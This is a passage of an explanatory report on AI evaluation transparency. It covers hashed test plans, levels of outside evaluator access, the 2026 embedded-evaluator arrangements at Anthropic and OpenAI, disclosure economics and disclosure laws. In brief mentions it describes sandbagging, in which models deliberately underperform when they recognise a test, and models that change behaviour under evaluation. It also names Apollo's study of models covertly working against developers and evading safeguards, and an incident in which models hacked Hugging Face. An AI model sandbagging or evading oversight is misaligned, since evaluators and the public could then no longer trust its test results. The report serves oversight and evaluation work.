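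The platform has no fields for answers to these questions, because Reuel and colleagues limited it to information that is likely to appear in published documents. They argue that forms people must fill in by hand seldom catch on. The platform has a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that the evaluators recorded before the test, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. If a developer answered that it had no unreported runs, outsiders would have to take its word for it. A hash lets them check part of the developer's account.

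### Committing to a test plan with a hash

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the code is 64 characters long however long the file is. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different one. No publicly known method can practically recover a file from its code or create two different files with the same code. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a plan without revealing the plan, and later prove that the plan hasn't changed.

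In the virology example, the procedure would work as follows:

1. Before the run, the engineers write a file with the questions, the marking rules, the version of the model and the 40% threshold. They add a long random number, so that nobody can discover the plan by guessing its contents and hashing each guess.
2. They publish the hash in a place that records the date and that they can't edit afterwards.
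3. They run the test and publish the plan with the report.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash of the published plan and compare it with the earlier one.

Suppose the model scores 54% and the developer, wanting a reassuring result, edits the plan so that any score below 60% counts as reassuring. The edited file will produce a different hash, so anyone who checks it will know that the developer changed something, though not what. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, the developer can put them in a separate file and publish only its hash. A government institute can then inspect the file and confirm that it matches the hash.

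Some changes are legitimate, such as correcting an error in the answer key. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to revise their interpretation after registering it, as long as they acknowledge the change. With a hash, the developer would publish both versions and explain the difference.

A hash proves only that a file existed by a certain date. The engineers may already have run the test by then and written the plan to suit the result. Publishing the hash before the model finishes training makes this harder, although scores from earlier checkpoints could still guide the plan. A developer could also publish hashes of five different plans and reveal only the one that gave the best result. The other four hashes would remain public, so people could ask what was in them. But if the developer ran a test without ever publishing a hash for it, outsiders wouldn't know to ask about it.

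The hash covers only the plan, so it doesn't prevent a developer from reporting a false score or secretly testing a different checkpoint. The developer could also hash the transcripts, which would stop it from editing them later without being detected, but outsiders couldn't tell from the hash whether a transcript was invented. The hash also doesn't show whether the plan was any good.

### A detailed report on a poor test

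A developer can fully document a bad test. If the 120 virology questions dealt only with techniques that nobody needs to make a weapon, the fuller report could still earn every point. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply with STREAM even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", and they write that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. Reuel and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of a rigorous evaluation. Partly for this reason, their platform gives no grades or pass marks, but they admit that they can't fully prevent readers from mistaking complete paperwork for rigor.

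This is a good reason not to treat a high score for reporting as a sign of safety, but a weaker reason not to publish, because outsiders often discover that a test is poor by reading how the developer ran it. OpenAI stated in its report on o3 that it had used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and that o3 did no better on it than its predecessor, o1. OpenAI didn't explain what this format might hide, but a reader who knew the format could suspect that the questions had become too easy to show a difference between the two models. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models the harder version and found that o3 had clearly improved.

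In the virology example, a specialist could see from the sample question that the techniques were irrelevant, and other readers would know where to look from the adviser's complaint. Readers of the two-sentence report would have no way to find the flaw. But publication helps only if someone competent reads the report, and few people have the expertise to assess a test of laboratory skills.

Even the fullest report would leave other flaws undetected. Readers can't find mistakes in questions they haven't seen, or check for contamination without the training data. They may not think of a dangerous skill that the developer didn't test. Scoring could make matters worse if developers responded by dropping badly documented tests, since STREAM doesn't deduct points for tests that a report never mentions.

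A reporting standard also won't stop a company that is prepared to deceive. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Both companies could have falsified a more detailed report too. To catch that kind of deception, someone outside the company has to run the test or see the original records. The same is true of the material that STREAM allows developers to withhold. If an independent body makes a statement about a hidden set of questions, the statement's reliability depends on how much access the developer gave that body.

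## The case for giving outside evaluators access

Third-party evaluators can check evidence that a developer can't safely publish. For example, a developer can show its virology questions to a few virologists from outside the company, who examine the model and the developer's evidence and publish their conclusions. Unless an evaluator leaks the confidential material, attackers can't use it, later models can't train on it, and rivals can't learn from it.

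Access can also expose what a developer would leave out of any report, such as the three unreported checkpoints in the virology example. An evaluator working inside the company could find those checkpoints' scores in the test records and ask the engineers why they reported only the fourth. The evaluator could also rerun the test, which would catch an invented score, or search the training data for the test questions.

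When outsiders evaluate a model, readers have to trust the evaluator rather than the developer. This is an improvement if the evaluator has less to gain from a reassuring result, but the evaluator also needs enough access to find problems and the freedom to publish them.

### What each level of access can reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the paper tries to clarify what that could mean. It focuses mainly on false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

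Evaluators with black-box access can send prompts to the model and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators study all the internal calculations and train the model further.

Suppose evaluators give the 120 virology questions to the public version of the model. Its filters block 60 of them, and it answers 33 of the rest correctly. Its score is 28%, far below the developer's reassuring level of 40%. The evaluators then get a version without the filters, which answers 65 questions correctly, or 54%. The lower score fairly measures what an ordinary customer can get from the model, but not what someone could get by defeating the filters or stealing the model.

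| What evaluators can use | False reassurance it can remove | Cost in security and staff time |
|---|---|---|
| The public version, after release | The developer's claim that its safeguards work in the product | Very little, but evaluators find any danger only after release, and usage limits may leave them with too few answers |
| An early version with its safeguards | The same claim, in time to fix the safeguards before release | Staff have to set up and support the access in the weeks before a launch |
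| A version without safeguards, with its reasoning | A low score that came from refusals or from a model that held back | A dishonest evaluator, or a thief with the evaluator's password, could use the model for a cyberattack |
| Word probabilities and other limited internals | A low score that came from chance or from a series of near misses | Evaluators could work out the model's size and design |
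| Full internals and further training | A low score that hid a skill which prompts don't bring out but a little training does | The greatest risk of theft or tampering; engineers have to build and supervise the access |
| Company records | A good result that came from contamination, weak elicitation or a convenient choice of checkpoint | Trade secrets and security weaknesses could leak; staff have to find documents and answer questions |

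Even an unfiltered model can score below its actual ability, because some models deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can sometimes detect sandbagging in the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave several organisations access to the reasoning of early GPT-5 checkpoints for this purpose, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

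The most demanding tests may need more equipment than evaluators have. Before releasing gpt-oss, which anyone can download, OpenAI tried to train the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker might achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated the experiment. OpenAI instead showed outside evaluators its methods and results over several weeks, and reports that it changed the training in response to their comments. This kind of review requires few resources from the evaluators, but they depend on the company's own experiments.

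Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator in London, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators who find a fault in their harness may be unable to repeat the run, so they risk the same misleadingly low score as a developer that rushes its elicitation. The longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues consider last more than 20 working days, and can take up the developer's staff time and interfere with its release schedule.

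Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access for outside evaluators. A minor update would call for black-box access and minimal information, and a model significantly more capable than the last would call for grey-box access and substantial information. They reserve white-box access and comprehensive information for cases such as a step-change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the evaluation's result. They interpret the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" as matching these three levels.

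### Protecting the developer's secrets

An evaluator who works with several developers could pass one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage such risks with methods from other industries. A developer can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, log every file they open, and let them analyse the model through software without giving them a copy. It can also appoint one employee to handle their requests. These precautions seem sensible, but the case for them rests on analogy with other industries, and there is little evidence yet on how well they work for AI models.

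Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of paid credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. To limit what its staff know, METR also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and researchers who work on an unreleased model refer to it only by a codename (METR, 2026).

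A developer can reduce this risk by keeping its secrets on its own computers and having evaluators use those computers. This is a practical reason for using embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. But a company that supplies the computers may be able to see what its evaluators are looking at.

### Testing a released model without an invitation

Outsiders can test a released model without a contract, so the developer doesn't choose them or limit what they study. But developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A researcher who looks for jailbreaks in order to report them may still lose their account or, in principle, face a lawsuit.

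Some researchers have therefore asked developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. In return, testers would protect users' data and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. Developers can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker from their prompts, so an independent body might have to register testers in advance. A safe harbour would expose few trade secrets because it covers only what customers can already use, so it wouldn't give testers access to unfiltered versions or company records.

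If a developer lets anyone download its model, testers can run it on their own computers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past assessments and marks those of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having had no company involvement. Nearly all the others were partnerships.

### A shared testing service

So far, outside testers have worked mainly on risks. A 2026 proposal would extend their role to every score that a developer publishes at a launch, including the scores for coding and science. It would work in three steps:

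1. At least a week before the launch, the developer gives an independent tester access to a checkpoint and lists the tests it wants.
2. The tester runs them in a standard harness. If the developer prefers its own harness, the tester runs the tests in that as well.
3. The tester publishes the results on the day of the launch, having committed in advance to do so.

In the code-repair example, the tester might report that the model solved 78% of the tasks in the developer's harness and 66% in the standard one. The first figure would be useful to customers who use the developer's software, and the second to those comparing the model with a rival's, because the rival's model would have run under the same conditions. At present, even one developer's scores on the same coding test may not be comparable over time, because developers change the number of attempts, the tools and sometimes the set of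 tasks.

The tester could also run private tests on many companies' models. The developer in the example could hand over the 70 code-repair tasks it had kept secret, and the tester would publish each model's score without the tasks. Readers could then compare the companies' models on an unpublished test. However, the developer that wrote the tasks could still have tuned its model on them. The tester would also have to send the tasks to the other companies' servers, where they could end up in training data. OpenAI has given some outside testers access without keeping a record of their prompts, but testers have to trust a company to do this.

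Under this plan, developers choose which tests to submit. A developer could run twenty tests in private and ask for only the twelve on which its model did well. The tester could prevent this by requiring every developer to submit a core set of tests. A week is enough time for automated tests but little time to investigate a dangerous skill, so the service would add to the work of risk evaluators rather than replace it.

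The proposal favours nonprofit testers funded by companies, governments and donors. No tester should depend on any single funder, and companies should hold no seats on its board. Developers may see little reason to join, since each can now choose the method that makes its model look best. Governments and other large customers could change this by refusing to buy models that no outsider has tested.

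### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

The proposal calls for a checkpoint extremely similar to the released model, but acknowledges that the similarity is hard to verify. After the test, a developer might train the model further or compress it so that it costs less to run.

The simplest check is to repeat some of the tests on the public version. This would reveal a large change in ability, but a small one could be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between runs. The public version's filters would also lower its score on dangerous questions, even if the underlying model had not changed.

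Grey-box access allows a finer comparison. The tester sends the same few hundred prompts to both versions and compares the probabilities each version gives to every possible next word. If these match almost exactly, the two are very probably the same model. Running the same model on different chips can cause tiny differences, so the tester has to decide beforehand how much difference to allow.

A hash can also identify a model, since a model is stored as a set of files. The evaluator calculates the hash of the files it tested and compares it with the hash of the files on the developer's public servers. But someone who only sends prompts over the internet can't tell which files produced the answers, so the evaluator needs access to the servers to make the comparison. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever the developer updated the model.

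### Comparisons with crash tests and audits

The European programme Euro NCAP has published independent crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. At first they attacked the programme, saying no car could earn the top rating, but five months later a Volvo did. Euro NCAP has since changed its tests many times, and it states that ratings from different periods cannot be compared. This suggests that a tester can keep a standard method up to date without misleading customers.

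The comparison with car crash tests works well for capability scores, which customers use to choose between products, but it is weaker for risks. Car buyers will pay for a good crash rating because they want the car to protect them. A model that helps someone make a virus endangers people who never bought it, so customers may not reward the developer for reducing that danger. Crash testers can also buy a car from a dealer, whereas evaluators testing a model before release need the developer to supply the checkpoint. And although a car can't perform better because it is in a crash test, a model may recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

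Financial auditing is more like embedded evaluation. An auditor reads a company's confidential records and publishes an opinion on its accounts without publishing the records. But companies prepare their own accounts, so auditing is a better precedent for having outsiders review a developer's evidence than for having them run the tests in the developer's place.

The history of auditing also suggests that outside evaluators need common rules and oversight. The United States established common accounting rules after the Great Depression. In 2002, it created a public board to oversee auditors after a series of corporate scandals, including one at the energy company Enron, which had paid its auditor for consulting as well as for audits. AI evaluators now do similar work, but they have no agreed rules for what to examine and no public body to inspect how well they do it.

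### The terms in force in late 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give embedded evaluators "employee-like" access. Both companies have since announced their first arrangements, which differ considerably.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic let in six METR employees in October and can't veto what they publish. Anthropic gave them company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

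OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, each with its own subject, as set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the details for three of them:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the team as six and the length of the pilot as four months.
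- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

The fourth is Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, which has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

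| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for METR; less for its other evaluators | One agreed subject for each organisation |
| Veto | None over METR's reports; Anthropic approves reports by evaluators that are new to it | OpenAI says it doesn't seek to approve whole reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions; METR can disclose that it did so | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Apollo and Transluce can explain how these affected their conclusions |
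| Delay | METR published an assessment three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement | OpenAI's rules include disclosure periods, which can delay publication |
| Payment | METR takes none; Anthropic and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years | METR and Transluce take none; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |

A developer's right to redact can be broad. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November 5 assessment, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it listed in general terms what it could and couldn't discuss. Such disclosures help readers judge how much of a report's conclusion they must take on trust, even though they can't check the conclusion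 themselves.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. OpenAI had to approve the Transluce staff, and it decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

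Critics think these arrangements fall well short of OpenAI's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule may well keep employees with bad news silent. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

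Apollo has acknowledged that the limits could leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models would act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and considers all four organisations good choices, but agrees that the pilots don't fulfil the promise.

Apollo's and Transluce's terms are still less restrictive than OpenAI's earlier contracts. Extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show that outside testers had to get written approval before publishing anything. The results of tests on unreleased models and the terms of the contract both counted as OpenAI's confidential information. Apollo and Transluce can now tell the public about the limits on what they may say, which testers under the earlier terms could not do.

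### The dispute over who controls publication

The companies did not offer these terms immediately. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators at one company from simultaneously working at another.

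Both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, according to the same sources. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes both companies' replies. Anthropic said the account didn't describe all its work with evaluators, because those it has an established relationship with choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it reviews and approves new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

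Reuters' sources were anonymous, but the companies' answers are compatible with much of what the sources said, and the terms announced later are consistent with evaluators having won concessions in a negotiation. One contract that Reuters saw was more favorable to evaluators. According to its text, the developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

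Another person told Reuters that the information a developer most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a risk. For example, a developer's training method is a trade secret, but it may also explain why a model learned to deceive. Redacting it protects the company from rivals but also removes the evidence for the evaluator's conclusion. Better contracts can't remove this conflict, but they can let someone other than the developer decide what to redact.

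### How independent the evaluators are

In September 2026, a month before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges considers this comparison so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

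METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works in a shared research centre that houses some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the legal test for auditors. Gyges credits METR for disclosing the ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Such rules are harder to apply strictly in a small field, where many of the people who know enough to evaluate a model have worked with those who build them.

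Evaluators can more easily defend their financial independence. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees to survive. But it still depends on their cooperation, and an evaluator whose reputation rests on access to unreleased models has a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it.

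Other evaluators take money. OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer to pay all its outside assessors because, it said, the field needs stable funding. It also said that no payment depended on the results, though an evaluator may still hope for another contract. Goodfire's position is unusual because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the company down. Mowshowitz cites the report but thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

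Accenture's role is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture's wider business is helping companies and governments use AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. If every developer paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, an evaluator's next contract would depend less on a favourable report.

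Six people can't follow everything at a company of Anthropic's size, but they can investigate a few questions well if they choose the questions themselves, so the freedom to set priorities matters as much as the number of staff. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Gyges's objection about power is the hardest to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors for writing a critical report, but Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Anthropic replies that embedded evaluators are meant to make its accountability "more verifiable" and that safety remains its own responsibility. By that account, METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous but can't stop Anthropic from releasing it. METR's reports can still influence customers, investors and legislators,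 as long as Anthropic keeps giving it access.

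## Will developers disclose without being required to?

Embedded evaluators depend on developers' goodwill, and until recently so did almost everything else outsiders knew about AI tests. Economists have long asked whether sellers who know more than their customers will share that information even if the law doesn't require it. The earliest formal answer was that nearly all will, because customers assume the worst of a seller who says nothing.

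### Why silence can be self-defeating

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each set out the argument. Suppose many developers sell one model each, and the models' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every developer has tested its model and knows the score, which it can publish or withhold but can't falsify. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, so a model they expect to have a quality of 60 sells for 60.

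Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If no developer published, buyers would pay the average, 50, for every model. A developer whose model scored 80 could then gain 30 by publishing, and every other developer above 50 would also gain. Once they have all published, the remaining scores are between 0 and 50, so buyers pay only 25 for a model without a published score, and developers between 25 and 50 have a reason to publish. The price then falls to 12.5 and then to 6.25, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues until every developer with a score above 0 has published.

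Voluntary disclosure works this way only if publishing itself has no downside for the developer, buyers know that the developer has a score, and they draw the right conclusion when they don't see it. If these conditions held in practice, nobody would need a disclosure law, but all three can fail for AI evaluations.

### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a cost of publishing, such as the help that a result gives to competitors. Suppose the cost is equivalent to 10 points of quality. Some developers will now keep quiet, and the score at which they start to publish can be worked out in four steps:

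1. Call that score *t*. Developers above *t* publish, and those below it don't.
2. Buyers understand this, so they know that silent models lie between 0 and *t*. They pay the average, which is *t*/2.
3. A developer whose score is exactly *t* must do equally well either way. If it publishes, it gets *t* − 10. If it keeps quiet, it gets *t*/2.
4. Setting these equal gives *t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

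A developer with a score of 25 publishes because it gets 15 by publishing and 10 by keeping quiet. One with a score of 15 keeps quiet because it would get only 5 by publishing. Buyers pay 10 for models with unpublished scores, which matches those models' average quality, but they can't tell a model that scored 2 from one that scored 18. The threshold for publishing is always twice the cost, so a cost of 30 points would hide every score below 60.

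### When there may be no result to publish

In Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), publishing is free, but buyers don't know whether the seller has anything to publish. If there is a 25% chance that a developer never ran the test, a developer with a bad score can keep quiet and pass for one that has no score.

In a hypothetical group of 120 developers, 30 ran no test and 90 did. The untested models are no better or worse than the rest, so their average quality is 50.

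1. Again, call the threshold *t*. Of the 90 developers with a score, the share below *t* is *t*/100, so 0.9*t* of them keep quiet. Their average score is *t*/2.
2. The silent group has 30 + 0.9*t* members. Their combined quality is 30 × 50 from the untested models plus 0.9*t* × *t*/2 from the hidden ones, or 1,500 + 0.45*t*².
3. Publishing is free, so a developer at the threshold gets *t* if it publishes. To do equally well by keeping quiet, it needs the silent group's average to be *t* as well: 1,500 + 0.45*t*² = *t* × (30 + 0.9*t*).
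4. This simplifies to 3*t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, whose only positive solution is *t* = 33⅓.

We can check this answer by averaging the hidden results with the untested models. A third of the 90 tested developers score below 33⅓, so 30 results are hidden, and they average about 16.7. The 30 untested models average 50, which brings the combined average to 33⅓. Buyers therefore pay twice the average worth of the models with hidden results, and too little for the untested ones.

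Dye's result, unlike Verrecchia's, suggests a remedy. If a public register listed which developers had run the test, but not their scores, the 30 with bad results could no longer pass for untested. Buyers would value them separately from untested developers, the best of them would publish, and the unraveling would start again. A developer like the one described earlier, whose 78% on code repair never appears in its system card, benefits because the public doesn't know that the test exists.

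### Are people suspicious enough?

Both models assume that buyers reason correctly about silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested that assumption in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). In each round of their laboratory game, one player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a high one.

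If unraveling held, everyone with a number above 1 would report it, and guessers would take silence to mean 1. In the experiment, players reported high numbers but often withheld low ones. Withholding benefited them because guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high on average, as the players who withheld numbers had largely expected. Guessers became suspicious enough only after repeated feedback showed them how low the hidden numbers had been.

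People who use AI models rarely get that kind of feedback. Someone who assumes that a missing biological risk score was probably fine may never learn what it was. A laboratory game with small stakes is weak evidence about large corporate customers, who, unlike the public, can ask questions and negotiate before they sign a contract.

Evidence from AI also suggests that users don't penalize developers for disclosing little. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted terms related to safety and governance in the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. Popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts, while the developer's identity mattered much more. If users penalized developers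 for disclosing little, better-documented models should be more popular. However, counting keywords is a crude way to measure disclosure, and people may accept thinner documentation for a free model than they would from a paid supplier.

Large companies also seem to think they can withhold information without much harm to their business. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. According to Wan and colleagues, one company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other companies. Few customers are likely to have concluded from these refusals that the companies' models were the worst on the market.

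But companies can be prompted to disclose by a direct request. Of 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the Biden administration, 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protected their models from theft. The Index then included a question about this, and 8 of the 13 companies scored in 2025 got the point, some by disclosing their measures for the first time. Silence is more awkward for a named company that has been asked a specific question. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle of the Index, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

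### Scores that sell and scores that bring lawsuits

Far more companies in the Index reported capability evaluations than risk evaluations. Wan and colleagues argue that this is because good capability results support a company's marketing, while reporting risks could increase its liability and make consumers and businesses more likely to sue. Results showing that a model is dangerous can also lead to regulation.

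The same pattern appears elsewhere in the Index. Every company published its terms of use, which can help it defend itself in court. Few said much about their training data, and that information could help the authors and publishers suing AI companies over copyright. Legal incentives don't explain all the differences, since IBM can be sued in the same courts as its competitors and disclosed far more. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation results from each company's own choices.

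Unraveling should also apply to danger scores, starting with the lowest. The developer with the safest model publishes first, the next safest follows, and everyone takes silence as a sign of danger. One obstacle is that most of the people at risk are not customers. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 10 points as before, and customers pay for only half of the safety they expect. A developer whose score *t* is at the threshold for publishing gets *t*/2 − 10 by publishing and *t*/4 by keeping quiet, so the threshold rises from 20 to 40. If customers pay for only a fifth of the safety, the threshold is 100 and nobody publishes, even though the danger to everyone else hasn't changed.

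The example assumes that publishing has the same drawbacks for every developer. In practice, the drawbacks are probably greater for a bad result than for a good one, which gives the developers of dangerous models even more reason to withhold their results. Developers with good results may hesitate too, because a company that publishes a good result this year will have to explain why if it stops publishing next year.

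Some evaluation results that show a model is dangerous also help sell it. A model that can find security holes is useful to the people who have to close them, and announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also signals to investors that it is powerful. Commercial incentives are therefore more likely to lead developers to publish results on hacking than results on, say, a model's willingness to deceive its users, which no customer wants.

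### What the law requires in December 2026

Two American states and the European Union now have laws that require the largest developers to disclose some information, though New York's doesn't take effect until January.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers of the same kinds of models, with the same revenue test for the main duties | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU; the risk duties apply to the most capable, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |
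| What must be public | A safety framework; with each new model, a summary of the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any role for third-party evaluators | Largely the same | Under the Act, a summary of the training data but no test results; under the Code, a summary of the risk results and safeguards where the public needs it to assess or reduce the risk |
| What goes only to officials | Reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours; summaries of the risks from internal use; a disclosure statement about the company | Technical documentation, including test results; reports of serious incidents; under the Code, a full report on each model |
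| What the developer may redact | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Under the Code, details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| When it applies | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 |

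California's SB 53 succeeds a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53's approach as "very light-touch". Every developer of a covered model must publish basic facts about the model when releasing it, such as the languages it supports and its intended uses. Only large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a system card can satisfy these requirements. A developer that redacts something must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

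SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish capability scores, prompts, code or test questions. It covers only the results of assessments that the developer's own safety framework requires, so a developer with an undemanding framework will have less to report. The two-sentence account of the virology test described earlier, with its score of 54% and its reassuring conclusion, might well count as a summary of an assessment and its result. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor could perhaps use that rule against a developer whose own data contradicted its conclusion.

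The law requires less public disclosure about models that a company uses only internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments for these models too. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the final amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law (DWT, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

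**New York.** The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and they then replaced much of its text with text from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law covers the same models as California's. New York goes further than California on enforcement. A new office within its Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, make detailed rules and charge developers for its costs. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

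The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and document both. Neither American law requires testing as directly. Developers show the documents to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

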